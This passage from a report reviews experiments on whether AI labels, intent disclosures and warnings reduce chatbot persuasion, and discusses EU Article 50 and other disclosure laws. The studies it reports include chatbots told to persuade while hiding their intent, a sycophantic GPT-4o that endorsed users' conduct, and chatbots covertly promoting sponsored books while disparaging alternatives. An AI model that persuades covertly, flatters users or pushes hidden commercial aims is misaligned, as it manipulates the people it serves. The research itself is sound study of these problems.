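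The evidence from social media is less consistent. Researchers ran eight experiments and analysed TikTok after it introduced its AI disclosure policy. They found that disclosures reduced engagement, partly because viewers felt less connected to the creator. But Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure increased engagement, even though viewers thought less of the videos' quality.

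None of this research concerns political arguments, and people may care more about the effort behind a video or a handmade product than behind a case for paying athletes. There is even a hint in the other direction in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, where 42.7% of the people assigned to the AI label dropped out, compared with 47.5% of those assigned to the expert label. Tormala's participants were also more willing to look for further information when the argument came from an AI.

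If labels reduce readership of political posts as they reduce clicks on ads, that loss could matter more than any effect on people who keep reading. Suppose 100 people would open an unlabelled post and move 9 points each. A label that turns 31 of them away removes 31% of the post's total influence, even if the other 69 still move 9 points. For people who read the message, the interval reported by Gallegos and colleagues allows a reduction of at most 18%, and their survey could not have detected a loss of readers.

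## Disclosing what the AI is trying to do, and what the law requires

Most disclosure laws require only a statement that an AI is involved, much like the labels in the experiments on policy messages and conspiracy theories. In August and September 2026, two research teams published tests of a stronger notice, which told people that a chatbot was, or might be, trying to change their minds. Attitude change fell by roughly half.

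### What the law asks for

The European Union's disclosure rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The text, published as the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires the provider of a chatbot, usually the company that developed it, to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and attentive person. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where an average user would have almost no doubt. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, although the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as health advice.

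A separate rule requires organisations to disclose when an AI wrote text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. They are exempt if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content. The review must include fact-checking, not just spelling corrections. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rules do not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

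The editorial exception probably covers a lot of persuasive writing. If a campaign group had an AI draft an article on drug imports, checked the facts and published it under its own name, it could apparently leave out the label. Even the messages Gallegos and colleagues tested might have qualified, since the team corrected factual errors by hand. The rule mainly affects text that nobody has checked, such as articles on EU policy that a website posts automatically.

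An amendment to the EU's AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, just before these rules took effect. As the National Law Review explains, it postponed many obligations for high-risk AI systems. In Article 50, it changed only the paragraph on codes of practice, so the duties for chatbots and published text began on schedule. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, which let software detect AI output but don't inform readers directly.

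China's rules are broader. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) describes a regulation from September 2025 that requires both visible labels and hidden metadata on all AI-generated content, including text. It also penalises anyone who removes a label or passes off human work as AI-generated. In the United States, members of Congress introduced two bills with similar aims in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, but neither passed (Stanford HAI, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, 2025).

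### A notice that quotes the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each of 1,500 UK adults discussed one of 60 policy issues with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a given position with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot and gave their opinions before and after.

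The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups, and only the notice differed.

| Group | What participants saw | Average attitude change (points) | Share who said they had talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | The chat window alone | 12.6 | 98% |
| AI label | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 | 99% |
| Intent disclosure | The same card with the chatbot's goal, method and instructions added, and a banner saying it was there to change their opinion | 6.3 | 99% |

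An intent disclosure tells people both that they are dealing with an AI and what it has been told to persuade them of. The card in this experiment named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted part of its instructions and warned that it would not admit it was trying to persuade. After adjusting for starting opinions, the researchers estimated that the card reduced attitude change by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

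For the AI label, they used an equivalence test with a limit of 3.7 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. The adjusted difference from no notice was 0.06 points, and its 90% interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, fell within the limit. The limit is generous, because a loss of 3.7 points would be 29% of the chatbot's effect without a notice. But even at the edge of the interval, the label would reduce that effect by only about 16%.

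The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone who wasn't shown a label realised this, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about situations in which people would assume they were talking to a human unless told otherwise. A disclosure rule may matter more there, as the COVID-19 experiment suggests.

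People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more. In their chat messages, 15.5% used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those with no notice and 7.5% of those with the AI label. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. This fits the theory of persuasion knowledge. However, the researchers measured most of these reactions after the final opinion question, so they cannot show that the reactions caused the smaller shift in opinion.

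The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 issues. This is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it sounds, because the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so the reduction may be smaller on others.

### A general warning

A much simpler notice may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present only one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". It did not describe what the chatbot in the experiment would do.

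In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points (interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some saw the general warning, and others saw a longer version that also told them which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the longer one by 3.5, but the difference was not significant.

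Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The percentage is less certain than this interval suggests, because combining the results in points instead gave a reduction of 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change without a warning. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, so a quarter is not necessarily the better estimate, but the evidence that warnings reduced attitude change is stronger than the evidence that they halved it.

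The chatbot's effect is also hard to measure in these experiments, because the chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting opinion. People who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one the second time, even if nobody has persuaded them. Part of the 8.42 points may therefore not be persuasion. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages indicate. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, because this shift toward moderate answers affects both groups.

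### Which part of the notice works?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their intent disclosure as a package, so they can't tell whether the goal, the quoted instructions or the warning about concealment produced the effect. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that people mainly need a reminder that an AI can have an agenda. Also telling them which side it would take had no detectable further effect. However, the estimates for both warnings had intervals nearly seven points wide, so the study could easily have missed an extra benefit of a point or two.

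The general warning also combined two messages: that AI answers may be inaccurate and that AI can try to persuade. Either could have made people more sceptical. An experiment with separate warnings about accuracy and persuasion would show the effect of each.

Participants' answers may also not reflect their actual opinions. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded, and can repeat her first answer. Unlike a plain AI label, an intent disclosure may therefore put one group under different pressure from the others.

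The disagreement in the chats counts against this explanation, because participants wrote those messages before anyone asked for their final opinion. But a person who wants to appear independent might also argue back in the chat. In their first experiment, Orchinik and Rand included a more demanding measure, a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. They averaged it with four opinion questions, so the result doesn't show whether the warning changed that choice. Asking for people's opinions again weeks later, in a survey that seemed unrelated, would be a better test.

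### Warnings that did little

Two other experiments from 2026 are less encouraging. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. They saw either no banner, a banner saying the chatbot was an AI, one adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or one that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

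The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. Here too, ratings of the source changed more than people's judgments and intentions.

The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit from the warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and the intervals include reductions of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. Even a reduction of that size would be smaller than the effect in the UK, where disclosing intent reduced attitude change by 0.25 standard deviations.

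The other experiment measured what people chose rather than what they said. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. Participants picked a sponsored book 26.8% of the time when the chatbot only listed those books first, and 61.2% of the time when it was instructed to promote them. With an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, they still picked one 55.5% of the time.

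The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a drop of about 12.5 points to a rise of about one. The notices therefore removed about a sixth of the 34.4 points that active promotion had added, and at most slightly over a third. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers collected data for the two conditions about three weeks apart.

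The "Sponsored" label may have failed because it marked the books rather than the chatbot's arguments. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and that shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did this more. A shopper could discount praise for a labelled book and still be put off the unlabelled alternatives.

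This can't explain the flattery result, because those warnings did describe the chatbot's behaviour. People may find it easier to resist an argument against their views than advice they welcome. Most participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments had an existing opinion to defend, while the flattered participants were hearing that they had done nothing wrong. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data don't support this idea, because their intent disclosure increased counterarguing by a similar amount whether or not people already supported the policy.

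The results also fit the possibility that warnings mostly change the political opinions people report, rather than the opinions themselves. The book experiment, which measured actual choices, found the weaker effect. But it also differed in subject and in the wording of its notice, so the comparison is inconclusive, and political experiments that measure behaviour would help.

### Arguments for and against mandatory labels

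Much of the case for disclosure holds even if disclosure doesn't make messages less persuasive. The European Commission wants people to make informed decisions and keep their autonomy. A voter may reasonably want to know that she is talking to a machine, even if she would agree with it anyway. A rule against AI posing as human also protects people who would confide in a person but not in a company's chatbot.

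The Commission also wants to reduce manipulation at scale, but a plain AI label seems to do little to prevent it. Before the rules applied, *AI-generated journalism* (2024) argued that Article 50 might do too little to protect news readers from manipulation. Stanford HAI recommends adding other measures, such as media literacy education and limits on how widely platforms spread AI-generated content.

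Disclosure could also help the public hold campaigns to account, but apparently only if it reveals what the campaign is trying to do. In the UK experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, while the AI label had neither effect.

One objection to disclosure rules is that the worst campaigns, such as covert foreign operations, have no reason to comply, and concealment seems to work. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to hide their intent, 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book, and participants rarely identified which books the chatbot had promoted. Intent disclosures are especially easy to abuse because the campaign itself supplies the information, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these disclosures should be binding and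 open to audit.

A general warning has an advantage here because the company that runs the chatbot could display it without knowing, or trusting, what a campaign has told the system to do. It would also avoid some objections to publishing a chatbot's instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) lists several of these objections, including the risk that attackers could use the wording to get around safeguards. But a warning on every chatbot would soon become familiar, and people may stop reading it.

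Warnings could also weaken messages that deserve to be believed. The experiments with intent disclosures and general warnings did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If a warning halved a health authority chatbot's effect on belief in vaccine myths, more people would go on believing them. Plain AI labels carry a similar risk, at least for credibility. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which people found headlines with an AI label less credible even when the headlines were accurate. More encouragingly, Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in generative AI overall, with an interval extending to a drop of 2.4 points out of 100.

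Labels may also affect how people see unlabelled content. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and labelled three of those six for some participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels made the labelled images seem less authentic by about 0.09 and the unlabelled images seem more authentic by 0.019. The increase was clear for genuine photographs but smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images, so the experiment doesn't establish that labelling some AI images makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic.

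For written arguments, the harm from this may be small. Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that if readers take an unlabelled policy message for human work, it will persuade them about as much as it otherwise would. They would still be wrong about who wrote it, and the EU's editorial exception makes that mistake more likely because it allows reviewed AI text to appear without a label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, those rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that political ads must carry a label that states the sponsor, the election concerned and the amounts paid. Under a similar rule for persuasive chatbots, people would learn who is behind the conversation and what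 that sponsor wants.

The Commission's guidelines call for AI agents, systems that can act on someone's behalf, to disclose whom they are acting for, but not what that person wants them to achieve. The UK experiment suggests that disclosing the purpose matters, but it did not test a notice that only named a sponsor. The nearest equivalent is the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, which made little difference. If lawmakers want a notice that reduces persuasion, the best-supported wording so far is a direct statement that the chatbot is trying to change the reader's mind.
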